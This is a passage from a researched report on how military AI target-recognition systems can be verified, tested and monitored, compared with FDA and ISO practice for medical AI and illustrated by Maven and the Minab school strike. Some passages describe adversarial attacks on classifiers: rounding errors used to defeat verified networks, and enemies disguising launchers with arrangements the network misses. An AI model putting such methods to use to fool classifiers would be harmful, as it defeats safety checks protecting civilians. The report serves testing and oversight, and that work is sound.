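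With 300 neurons, each either on or off, there could be 2^300 cases, which is about 1 followed by 90 zeros. In *Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a way to rule out most of them without checking each one. They tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. For all 42 networks they checked, they proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, but ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input that made one network violate a third property. Random testing could easily have missed that input.

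These proofs are much stronger than 3,000 trials without a failure, but they apply to a mathematical model of the network. They do not show that the radar measured the distance correctly, or that the ten properties are enough for safe flight. Computers also round their arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to construct inputs that fooled networks a verifier had classified as robust.

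### How far verification scales

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Brix et al., 2023) describes tasks that include an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. That is comparable to the computer-vision models in the Pentagon's guidebook, which may have hundreds of millions. But in that task, the tools had to show only that very small changes to a particular picture would not alter the network's answer.

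Guarantees against larger changes have come with much lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma and colleagues (2024) trained networks to be verifiable. The networks sorted pictures 32 pixels square into ten classes. When each pixel could change by up to about 3% of its range, the researchers could guarantee correct answers for about 35% of the test pictures. The same network was right on about 53% of unaltered pictures, while ordinary networks get more than 95% right. A programme that wanted such a guarantee for the vehicle marker might have to accept many more wrong marks in normal conditions.

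The main obstacle to verifying image recognition is the lack of a written property to prove, and faster computers will not solve that. "The other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has a formula that picks out the arrangements of pixels that show a civilian pick-up truck. Engineers can prove that the network's answer for one photographed truck stays the same if the picture gets slightly darker, but not that the network will recognise the next truck.

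### What a military operator can meet

A visual landing system for airliners has a fairly stable task. Runways stay where they are, their markings follow rules, and an airline can refuse to land in fog. The vehicle marker may have to work in a place that nobody named when the programme began, against people who want it to fail. The steps do not all suffer equally:

| Step | Can the vehicle marker's programme meet it? |
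|---|---|
| Set the level of rigour by the severity of harm | Yes |
| Trace and test the ordinary code around the network | Yes |
| Write an operational design domain | Yes, but it protects people only if commanders keep the aircraft inside it |
| Collect representative data | Partly, since the programme may have little access to the place of use before a war |
| Bound the error rate by trials | Only for the places and period from which the trials came |
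| Prove properties formally | For simple numerical functions and small changes to known pictures |

The Department of Defense's guidebook accepts that comprehensive testing of the traditional kind is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The guidebook contrasts these components with an aircraft, which has a performance envelope, such as a range of altitudes and speeds, within which its behaviour usually changes smoothly. Sudden changes, such as those near the speed of sound, can be predicted from physics. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur, and poor performance may occur at scattered points throughout the intended range of use.

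This undermines a common way to reduce testing, in which engineers test selected points and assume that performance in between will be similar. The vehicle marker might work at 500 metres and at 1,000 metres but fail at 700. The guidebook warns that such methods tend to overestimate how predictable the system is, so it advises programmes to measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case it recommends red-teaming, in which testers actively look for failures and use each result to choose the next test. Software can automate the search, but the available tools depend on an accredited simulation, and someone has to show that the simulated town resembles the real one.

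An enemy makes the gap between average and worst case much more serious. Suppose one in every 10,000 arrangements of roof load makes the network miss a rocket launcher. A test with 3,000 random arrangements has about a 74% chance of including none of these. The test still gives a valid bound on how often the error would occur by chance. But an enemy who discovers one of these arrangements can put it on every launcher, and the error rate on launchers could then approach 100%.

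According to the guidebook's summary of the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a review panel must check before formal development begins that plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including possible adversarial action. This requirement is sensible, but a test can include only the actions that testers think of. The review may not cover this aircraft, because a weapon that attacks only targets chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous.

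The directive also requires a demonstration, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct problems. Quick updates are valuable when an enemy changes tactics, but trials of the old network do not bound the error rate of a retrained one. Repeating 30,000 trials after each update would probably take too long. A programme could run automated tests on stored images, but these would show only that the network still handles the old cases.

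A smaller test where the system will be used may be more valuable. Before anyone relies on the network's marks, the aircraft could film 100 different civilian vehicles in the town, and analysts could label them without seeing what the network had marked. They should find about two wrong marks if the error rate is still 2%, and about 17 if builders' pick-ups have pushed it to 17%. One hundred vehicles are too few to show an error rate of one in 10,000, but they are enough to reveal a large loss of accuracy before the first attack. The analysts' labels may also be wrong, since nobody can inspect the vehicles up close. The unit would also have to repeat the test whenever the front line moves or the enemy starts disguising its launchers.

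## How medical regulators validate AI, control updates and collect failures

Medical regulators have been approving neural networks for years, while aviation authorities are still drafting their rules for them. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites a Reuters count of 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by February 2026, up from 950 in August 2024. In many of these devices, as in the vehicle marker, a network examines an image and draws a person's attention to part of it.

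### From intended use to duties after sale

A manufacturer first states the device's intended use: what it does, which patients it is for and who will use it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of software that checks hospital patients' chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The software moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue and works only with certain X-ray machines. A statement of intended use serves much the same purpose as an operational design domain.

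The manufacturer then manages risk under ISO 14971, whose steps come in much the same order as those of MIL-STD-882E. But it must also show that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the remaining risk, a comparison that the Pentagon's risk matrix does not include.

BSI, the British standards body, wrote *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) with the American association AAMI. The guide, which engineers usually call AAMI 34971, applies the ISO 14971 process to machine learning without adding requirements. It cites an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. A network that classifies vehicles could similarly learn to label any vehicle on a muddy track as military. The guide also warns that manufacturers often identify hazards from experience with similar devices, and that they may lack this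 experience for AI.

ISO published an international successor, *Medical devices* (2026), in June. In the final draft, ISO told manufacturers to set a network's acceptance criteria before development, since test results could otherwise influence them. ISO also wanted the risk team to include someone who knows how clinicians will use the device. Neither recommendation depends on the device being medical. However, the document excludes large language models and generative AI, so it would not cover a military chatbot that recommends targets.

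NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the ISO document's table of hazards but finds that the document gives little help with measurement. For example, it mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift (a gradual change in the data or in performance) without explaining how to choose them.

Next, the FDA wants the network tested on patient data that was not used to develop it, generally from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. It also asks whether the "reference standard", the method used to establish the right answer, is the best available. For a suspicious lump, that might be a biopsy.

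Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must also file reports, and the FDA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

### Approval by similarity and approval on new evidence

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA may ask for performance data, but the manufacturer does not always have to run a new clinical study. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A third route, De Novo, is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

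Approving a device because it is similar to one already approved saves repeated work, but small losses can accumulate. If each new device may detect two percentage points fewer tumours than its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, the loss could reach ten points after five generations, even though no reviewer accepted a loss of more than two.

The FDA has a partial safeguard for AI. If a manufacturer has updated a predicate under a plan approved in advance, competitors must compare their devices with the version that existed before those updates. The updated version can serve as a predicate too once the FDA clears it in a later submission.

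A military programme might similarly argue that its new network resembles an approved one because both have the same camera, purpose and number of parameters. This would be weak evidence, because two such networks can make quite different errors if their training images differ.

### Approving changes in advance

Retraining can correct old errors and introduce new ones, so a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that it still covers when a change needs a new submission. The December 2024 text describes the procedure as follows:

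1. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will do so, and whether every device will receive them or only some sites.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the new data, the retraining, the tests, the result that counts as a pass and the release of the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
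4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If problems with the plan remain, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.
5. The manufacturer retrains the network and compares it with both the original version and the latest one. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. It may test again only if the cause had nothing to do with the plan.
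6. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it, tells users what has changed and monitors the results. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version.

The comparison with the original version in step 5 guards against the gradual loss that can occur between generations of devices.

A plan may cover retraining for better accuracy, new sources of the same kind of input, or better performance in a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change listed in the plan will probably also need a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol.

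The FDA's invented examples translate easily to the vehicle marker. Suppose its plan lists only the first two changes below:

| Change to the vehicle marker | New review? | Medical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more loaded pick-up trucks to reduce wrong marks | No | Retraining a patient monitor to reduce false alarms |
| Add a daylight camera that meets a stated minimum quality | No | Running skin-lesion software on new smartphones |
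| Add a thermal camera | Yes | Using thermal images in the same skin software |
| Send marks directly to soldiers who are not trained operators | Yes | Letting the skin software advise patients directly |
| Judge test results by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol | Yes | Doing the same with software that recommends ventilator settings |

In the patient monitor example, the manufacturer must significantly reduce false alarms while keeping the detection rate within a fixed margin of the original. The vehicle marker's plan could likewise require that the network wrongly mark fewer civilian vehicles and that its detection rate be no more than one point below the original 95%. If the test included 2,000 different military vehicles, the margin of error would also be about one point, so a network that still marked 95% of them would only just pass. With 300 vehicles, the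 margin of error would be about 2.5 points, too wide to show whether the detection rate had stayed within the one-point limit.

The procedure is one of the most useful things a military programme could borrow, but it relies on developers foreseeing the changes. If an enemy starts hiding launchers under market awnings, developers may need an update that isn't in their plan. A new review would take time while the launchers kept firing, but skipping it would put an unassessed network into use. The Pentagon also wants to adopt new commercial models within weeks of their release, and replacing a whole model goes far beyond the specific changes the FDA intends the procedure to cover.

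According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised change control plans through all three approval routes. Its broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026.

### How well the system works

The published evidence for authorised devices is more limited than the procedure implies. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, manufacturers reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. Summaries for 93 devices didn't mention testing at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned performance in different demographic groups. Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300.

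*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%). Of those 505, 41 had a prospective study, which collects new data for the purpose, and 12 had a randomised trial. Manufacturers reported results by sex for 145 and by age group for 117. These figures cover only what the public summaries report, and the FDA may have seen other tests.

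Recalls are another partial record of failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common for devices without reported clinical validation. This doesn't prove that better validation would have prevented them, since the two groups of devices may differ in other ways. A recall can also be a simple software correction, and a device with no recalls may have unreported faults.

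The best-known failure at a new site involved a model that the FDA had not reviewed. Epic, a health-records company, sold hospitals software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

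At the alert level the team examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. That may explain some of the gap, but the need for tuning also supports testing at each new site, like the suggested trial on 100 vehicles in the town.

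The Michigan team could find the problem because the hospital's records showed which patients had developed sepsis. A military unit often has no comparable record of outcomes. Missing outcomes, unfamiliar settings and secrecy are mainly practical obstacles that effort and money can reduce. Military AI also differs from medical AI in principle, because the person at risk neither consents to its use nor benefits from it.

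### When nobody can confirm what was hit

Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, a second scan or a few months of waiting. Confirming that a military target was correctly identified can be harder, because the strike may destroy the evidence and investigators may be unable to reach the site. Even a good view of a wrecked pick-up truck may not show whether it was a military target, since the same truck can carry fighters one day and vegetables the next.

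Suppose an armed force carries out 100 strikes on marked vehicles, and investigators establish what was hit in 30 of them, finding 29 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle. The share of all strikes that hit a civilian vehicle could be anywhere from 1%, if the other 70 vehicles were all military, to 71%, if they were all civilian. A force that records every unresolved strike as a success will report 1%.

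If the investigators had chosen those 30 strikes at random, the best estimate would be about 3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 15%. But investigators are more likely to go where access is easy or someone has complained, which doesn't give a representative sample.

In practice, militaries can greatly undercount the strikes that kill civilians. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five of the US-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They covered only a few areas, and strikes can kill civilians even when the target was correctly identified, so the figures do not measure the error rate of target recognition. But the figures still suggest that a force's own records are a poor reference standard.

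The operator's rejections don't fill the gap, because they record only the operator's opinion. If the operator wrongly rejects a launcher and developers use that decision as a label, retraining will train the network to make the same mistake. NSF points out that ISO's guidance assumes a definable right answer and limited variation in the inputs, and both assumptions may be false for the vehicle marker.

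Programmes can recover some of the missing outcomes. Without attacking, the aircraft could follow marked vehicles until analysts see where they go and who gets out. In an exercise, testers know what every vehicle is. After real strikes, a force could send investigators to a random sample of the sites it can reach and list the rest as unresolved. Some outcomes will still be unknown, and those may include the worst errors.

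### Who bears the risk and who benefits

A patient who has a scan accepts some risk in the hope of better treatment. This consent is limited, because researchers often test AI on stored images without asking each patient, and a patient may not know that software has read a scan. But the patient can usually refuse treatment, complain or sue. A driver whose pick-up truck is filmed from an aircraft cannot opt out, and probably does not know that the aircraft is there.

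The benefit also goes to different people from those at risk. In medicine, the benefits and risks that a manufacturer weighs under ISO 14971 both fall largely on patients. A wrong mark endangers the driver, while a correct one mainly protects the soldiers whom the launcher would have hit. Under the law of war, the attacking commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the driver has no say. More test data would not change this, so a military programme cannot simply borrow medicine's comparison of benefit and risk.

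Civilians could still benefit if the network made strikes that would happen anyway more accurate. This seems the closest equivalent to a medical benefit. A programme could test for it by comparing operators with and without the marks, but it would also have to count the strikes. If the network halves the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles but allows three times as many strikes, 50% more civilian vehicles are hit.

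### Repeated use and outside reporting

A hospital may take thousands of chest X-rays a year with the same machines, so its staff can compare this month's errors with last month's. A war can change the buildings, vehicles and people in a town within weeks. The difference is one of degree, because the Epic case shows that hospitals differ too. A force can build up experience through exercises and through flights on which nobody acts on the marks, though it may have little time to do so before the front line moves.

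Medical manufacturers also have to report serious failures to a regulator that did not build the device. However, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the safety of AI devices. Many AI errors are also hard to recognise as device failures. If software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the hospital may record only a late diagnosis.

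Armed forces have a legitimate reason not to publish such reports, because an enemy could use a list of the network's errors to work out how to hide launchers. But outside inspectors with security clearance could still receive the reports, so this obstacle is mainly legal and institutional.

Congress ordered the Pentagon in 2017 to report each year on civilian casualties, but engineers cannot tell from an annual count which version of a network marked a vehicle. The FDA suggests that manufacturers plan how to track adverse events for each update. For every strike on a marked vehicle, the aircraft's programme could similarly record the software version, the images, the operator's decision and any later finding about who was inside. If mistaken strikes rose after an update, the unit could go back to the earlier version while engineers looked for the cause.

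## Training data that do not match the battlefield

Developers collect a network's training images months or years before a commander decides where to use it. If that place differs from those in the images, the network makes more errors. The marks on the operator's screen can then become much less reliable even though the network's overall accuracy barely changes.

### One network in two regions

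Suppose developers improve the vehicle marker until it finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 1% of the others. The aircraft films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It then moves to a region with the same mix of vehicles but different terrain, where the marker finds 80% of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 4% of the others.

| | Familiar region | New region |
|---|---|---|
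| Military vehicles marked | 95 | 80 |
| Military vehicles missed | 5 | 20 |
| Other vehicles wrongly marked | 99 | 396 |
| Share of marks that are right | 49% | 17% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 99% | 96% |

A test report that gave only the last row would show a loss of three percentage points. That row is a poor measure because a network that never marked a vehicle would also classify 99% of them correctly.

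The reliability of a mark depends on the network and on the place:

odds that a mark is right = (detection rate ÷ wrong-mark rate) × (military vehicles ÷ other vehicles)

In the familiar region the first ratio is 95, and there are 99 other vehicles for each military one, so a mark is about as likely to be wrong as right. In the new region the first ratio is 20, which gives about five wrong marks for every right one. Most of this decline comes from the higher wrong-mark rate. If only the detection rate had fallen, 45% of marks would still be right, but if only the wrong-mark rate had risen, 19% would be right.

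An operator who misses one in every 100 wrong marks would approve about one wrong attack per 10,000 vehicles in the familiar region and four in the new one. The increase could be larger, because the operator has 476 marks to check in the new region instead of 194.

How engineers should respond depends on what has changed. If only the mix of vehicles is different, the error rate for each type still holds, and they can recalculate the overall rate from the new mix. If snow or a different camera changes how vehicles look, they have to measure the error rates again. The hardest case is when vehicles look the same but are used differently. White pick-ups may have carried fighters in the last war and farm workers in this one, so more pictures of them won't help unless something else in the scene distinguishes the two uses.

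### How gaps in the data become errors

Armies have few images of enemy vehicles in combat. Training minimises the average error across all images, so 50 images of a new rocket launcher among 100,000 others carry only 0.05% of the weight, and a network can do well overall while getting all 50 wrong. The test set may also contain few launchers. A network that correctly identifies all 20 launchers in a test set could still miss about 14% of launchers in general, at the 95% upper confidence bound. Reviewers can find these shortages before training by counting the different vehicles, rather than the images, for each set of conditions in the operational design domain.

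A model can also fail in a region unlike the one it was trained or tuned for. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a subtler case from the same paper, developers train a model on many kinds of terrain but keep adjusting it until it does well in field trials in temperate Europe. The model could then do badly in the tropics even though its training set included tropical images.

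That is an argument, but measurements on civilian satellite images show a similar effect. For *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise land use from older images and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. It classified about 53% of them correctly overall, but only 32% in Africa, its worst region. On test images from the same years as the training images, it had classified about 58% correctly even in its worst region. A programme can check for this effect by leaving one region out of training and testing on it. A random split would hide the problem because frames of the same street would end up in both the training and test sets.

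Wrong labels are harder to detect by testing, because the same people often label the training and test images. They also do most damage where targets are rare. Suppose analysts label 10,000 vehicles, recognise all 100 military ones and mistake 1% of the rest for military. That adds 99 false examples, so nearly half of the vehicles labelled "military" are civilian. When tested against these labels, a network that repeats the mistakes gets a perfect score, while one that correctly classifies the 99 vehicles as civilian loses points. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Independent double labelling can reveal careless errors, but if both analysts share a mistaken assumption, a programme needs better evidence, such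 as an exercise in which testers know what every vehicle is.

Simulated images can fill some gaps, but they may leave out dirt, damage and the imperfections of a real camera. If developers simulate the enemy's vehicles and photograph civilian ones, the network may also learn to tell renderings from photographs instead of enemy vehicles from civilian ones. Testing it on photographed tanks and rendered vans would expose this quickly. Analysts could find the cause earlier by applying FMEA to the steps that produce the training set.

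### People the data misrepresent

Training data can be biased even when the system is used where the data were collected. They may contain few examples of some groups of people, or their labels may repeat the labellers' assumptions about those groups. If analysts labelled any group of young men around a pick-up as fighters, the network would learn to mark trucks with young men beside them, and a test that used the same labels would count those results as correct.

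Two research institutes, SIPRI in Stockholm and the United Nations' UNIDIR in Geneva, have examined what such bias means for armed forces. Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (UNIDIR, 2021) considers how assumptions about gender can enter a military system, from the collection and labelling of data to the system's use. Blanchard and Bruun's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI, 2024) covers bias more broadly and traces it to society, to development and to the way people use a system. An audit of the images would therefore miss some bias, such as that of an operator who accepts marks on one group's vehicles more readily than on another's. Testers could detect this by planting wrong marks on both groups' vehicles and comparing how many the operator approves for each group.

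SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) also connects bias to the law of war. Bias can make a system mistake a civilian for a fighter, and it can also distort the commander's estimate of civilian harm. Suppose a network that counts people in a street misses half of the children because its training images showed few of them. It could identify the military target correctly and still lead the commander to approve an attack that a correct count would have ruled out. Testing vehicle recognition alone would not reveal this error, so the programme has to include the count in its hazard analysis.

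These publications explain how bias could cause harm but provide little measured evidence from fielded weapons. Unlike the engineering standards, they address which people the errors harm. A programme could examine this by reporting error rates separately for each group it can identify. Some groups will be hard to identify from the air, and collecting more images of them means watching them more closely.

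### Commercial models and facts they never saw

Developers train large language models mostly on web text, which covers some places and languages much better than others and may contain nothing about a particular building. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign. Maven combines many intelligence feeds on one map. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast about Manson's book on Maven, describes a narrower role in which language models speed up the steps towards a decision but do not find targets in images.

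When such a model lacks a fact, it may invent a plausible answer. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. These rates do not apply to targeting, because the questions were not military and developers have since released newer models. But the same kind of failure matters there, because an invented answer about an obscure village may be as convincing as a true one.

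A programme usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so it cannot review that data as it would the vehicle images. It can still test the model on the task it will be used for. Testers could ask about 200 real sites and 200 invented ones, and count how often the model describes a site that does not exist. An STPA of the targeting process would then show whether anyone checks such descriptions before they reach a commander.

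Time for this work is short. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and that it set up a board that can waive testing requirements not fixed by statute.

### Published accuracy in the field

Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures for Maven in 2024. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an earlier Defense One report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. The two sets of figures cover different tasks, so they do not show that Maven became worse.

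The figures also don't measure how often Maven wrongly marks other vehicles as tanks. If it found 60 of 100 tanks among 10,000 vehicles and wrongly marked 1% of the other vehicles, 38% of its marks would be correct. With the same 60% of tanks found but a wrong-mark rate of 0.1%, 86% of its marks would be correct.

Maven has changed considerably since those measurements. Bateman and Manson recount that at the start of the Russian invasion in 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images, had the algorithms retrained overnight and began to find vehicles in the long column heading for Kyiv. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that by March 2026 Maven had more than 20,000 users and the Pentagon was making it a permanent programme. But *'Proyecto Maven'* (2026), an AFP report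 carried by Teleamazonas, noted in April that the Pentagon had not published the system's exact performance. Maven may well perform better than the 2024 figures suggest, but outsiders have no newer measurement.

Maven's algorithms have been difficult to adapt to another task. Manson says in the podcast that automatic target recognition has not worked well on the drones the Pentagon is developing. Developers had adapted the algorithms, which once looked for objects such as tanks in satellite images, to recognise Chinese ships from a drone, but the software recognised a destroyer only some of the time. Besides the unfamiliar images, Manson blames late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

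The clearest published example of shift is a US Air Force trial from 2021, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers trained an experimental program on images of a single surface-to-surface missile taken from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores implied about 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, called the program "confidently wrong", according to Air Force Times.

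Confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of marks scored at 90% are right. Training can achieve this on familiar images, but *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that calibration generally worsens as images become less like the training set. An operator who relied on the Air Force program's scores would have expected one mark in ten to be wrong, when about seven or eight were. These figures come from a general's remarks rather than a published evaluation, so they cannot be used to estimate another system's failure rate, but they show why a programme should check confidence scores in the place of use before displaying them.

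Even an accurate detection can lead to a wrong strike. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

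Shabibi also reports that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. These findings weaken claims of greater precision, but they do not show that Maven caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October, and an official said it was still going on. Most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

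Those officials said the information was old and nobody had corrected it. The school had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed a wall between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database for preparing targets. Reviewers looked at the building again in later years, but nobody updated that database.

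People's reliance on AI appears to have played a part. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so before the strike. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

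The campaign's pace left little time to notice the mistake. With Maven's help, staff did work on target lists in minutes that had once taken hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not establish what the software did.

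On this account, a better training set would not have saved the school. The outdated information was in the target database, and even an error-free vision network would not have corrected it. STPA is the analysis most likely to find such a fault in advance, because its diagram of the control structure would show that the 2019 note had no path to the people choosing targets. Analysts would also have to write down who checks the age of each entry.

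Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want targets to be checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Both ideas seem worthwhile, but a simpler measure would be an age limit on database entries, after which someone has to look at the site again. But with more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, a limit would have protected the school only if commanders were willing to delay strikes on targets that nobody had rechecked.

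### Lohn's levels of unfamiliarity

A programme that knows its data will not match the battlefield needs a way to state how much error it will tolerate there. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) proposes extending safety integrity levels, which grade the reliability of protective functions, to unfamiliar data.

Lohn first compares AI with the existing grades. The best image classifiers of the time failed more than once in 100 uses, which puts them at the lowest level at best. Systems that run continuously compare even less well. At ten images a second, a network processes 36,000 an hour, so it would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even a modest aviation target of one failure in 1,000 hours. Lohn concludes that AI has a reliability problem even before it is used in a new setting.

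Lohn altered 1,000 ordinary photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and covered patches, with ten degrees of each, and tested five neural networks on them. Accuracy usually fell gradually as the alterations increased, whereas the common description of AI as brittle suggests that it works well within some limits and collapses outside them. Many small covered patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch hiding the same area, which may help to explain why snow is so troublesome.

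A speech recognition system that Lohn discusses also got worse gradually. It got 3% to 13% of words wrong in recordings of people reading aloud, 8% to 23% with various accents and 22% to 43% with background noise. People also made more errors when the speech was accented or noisy, but fewer than the system did.

Lohn therefore suggests sorting inputs into levels of unfamiliarity, estimating how often each will occur and setting a permitted failure rate for each. The levels could be verbal, like the severity categories in other standards. With invented figures for the vehicle marker, the calculation might look like this:

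| Level | Civilian vehicles wrongly marked | Share of civilian vehicles, familiar region | Share, new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 1% | 70% | 30% |
| Nearly like it | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| Somewhat unfamiliar | 8% | 7% | 25% |
| Far from it | 20% | 2% | 12% |
| Very far from it | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| All civilian vehicles | | 2.5% wrongly marked | 6.5% wrongly marked |

The overall error rate more than doubles, even though the network's error rate at each level is unchanged. Both totals fall within SIL 1, which allows failure rates from 1% to 10%, so a single grade would hide the change. The error rates in the last two rows are above 10%, too high even for SIL 1. A programme could use the table to decide to keep the aircraft out of places where such vehicles are common.

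The main difficulty is deciding which row a vehicle belongs in. Lohn mentions several mathematical measures of distance from the training data, but a small distance does not guarantee a small error. A pick-up carrying pipes may look so much like a rocket launcher that it counts as familiar, and the network marks it for the same reason. Estimating the shares also requires information from the new region, so the method helps organise the uncertainty but does not remove it.

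The experiment gives limited support for expecting a gradual decline on the battlefield, because its blurs and patches are artificial. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), a study of 204 networks, found that performance on artificial changes was a poor guide to performance on natural ones. The Air Force program's result of about 25% after a change of sensor looks more like a collapse. Lohn's proposal would still apply if the decline were sudden, since a jump in the error rate between two rows is even more reason to measure each row separately.

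### Collecting, simulating and retraining

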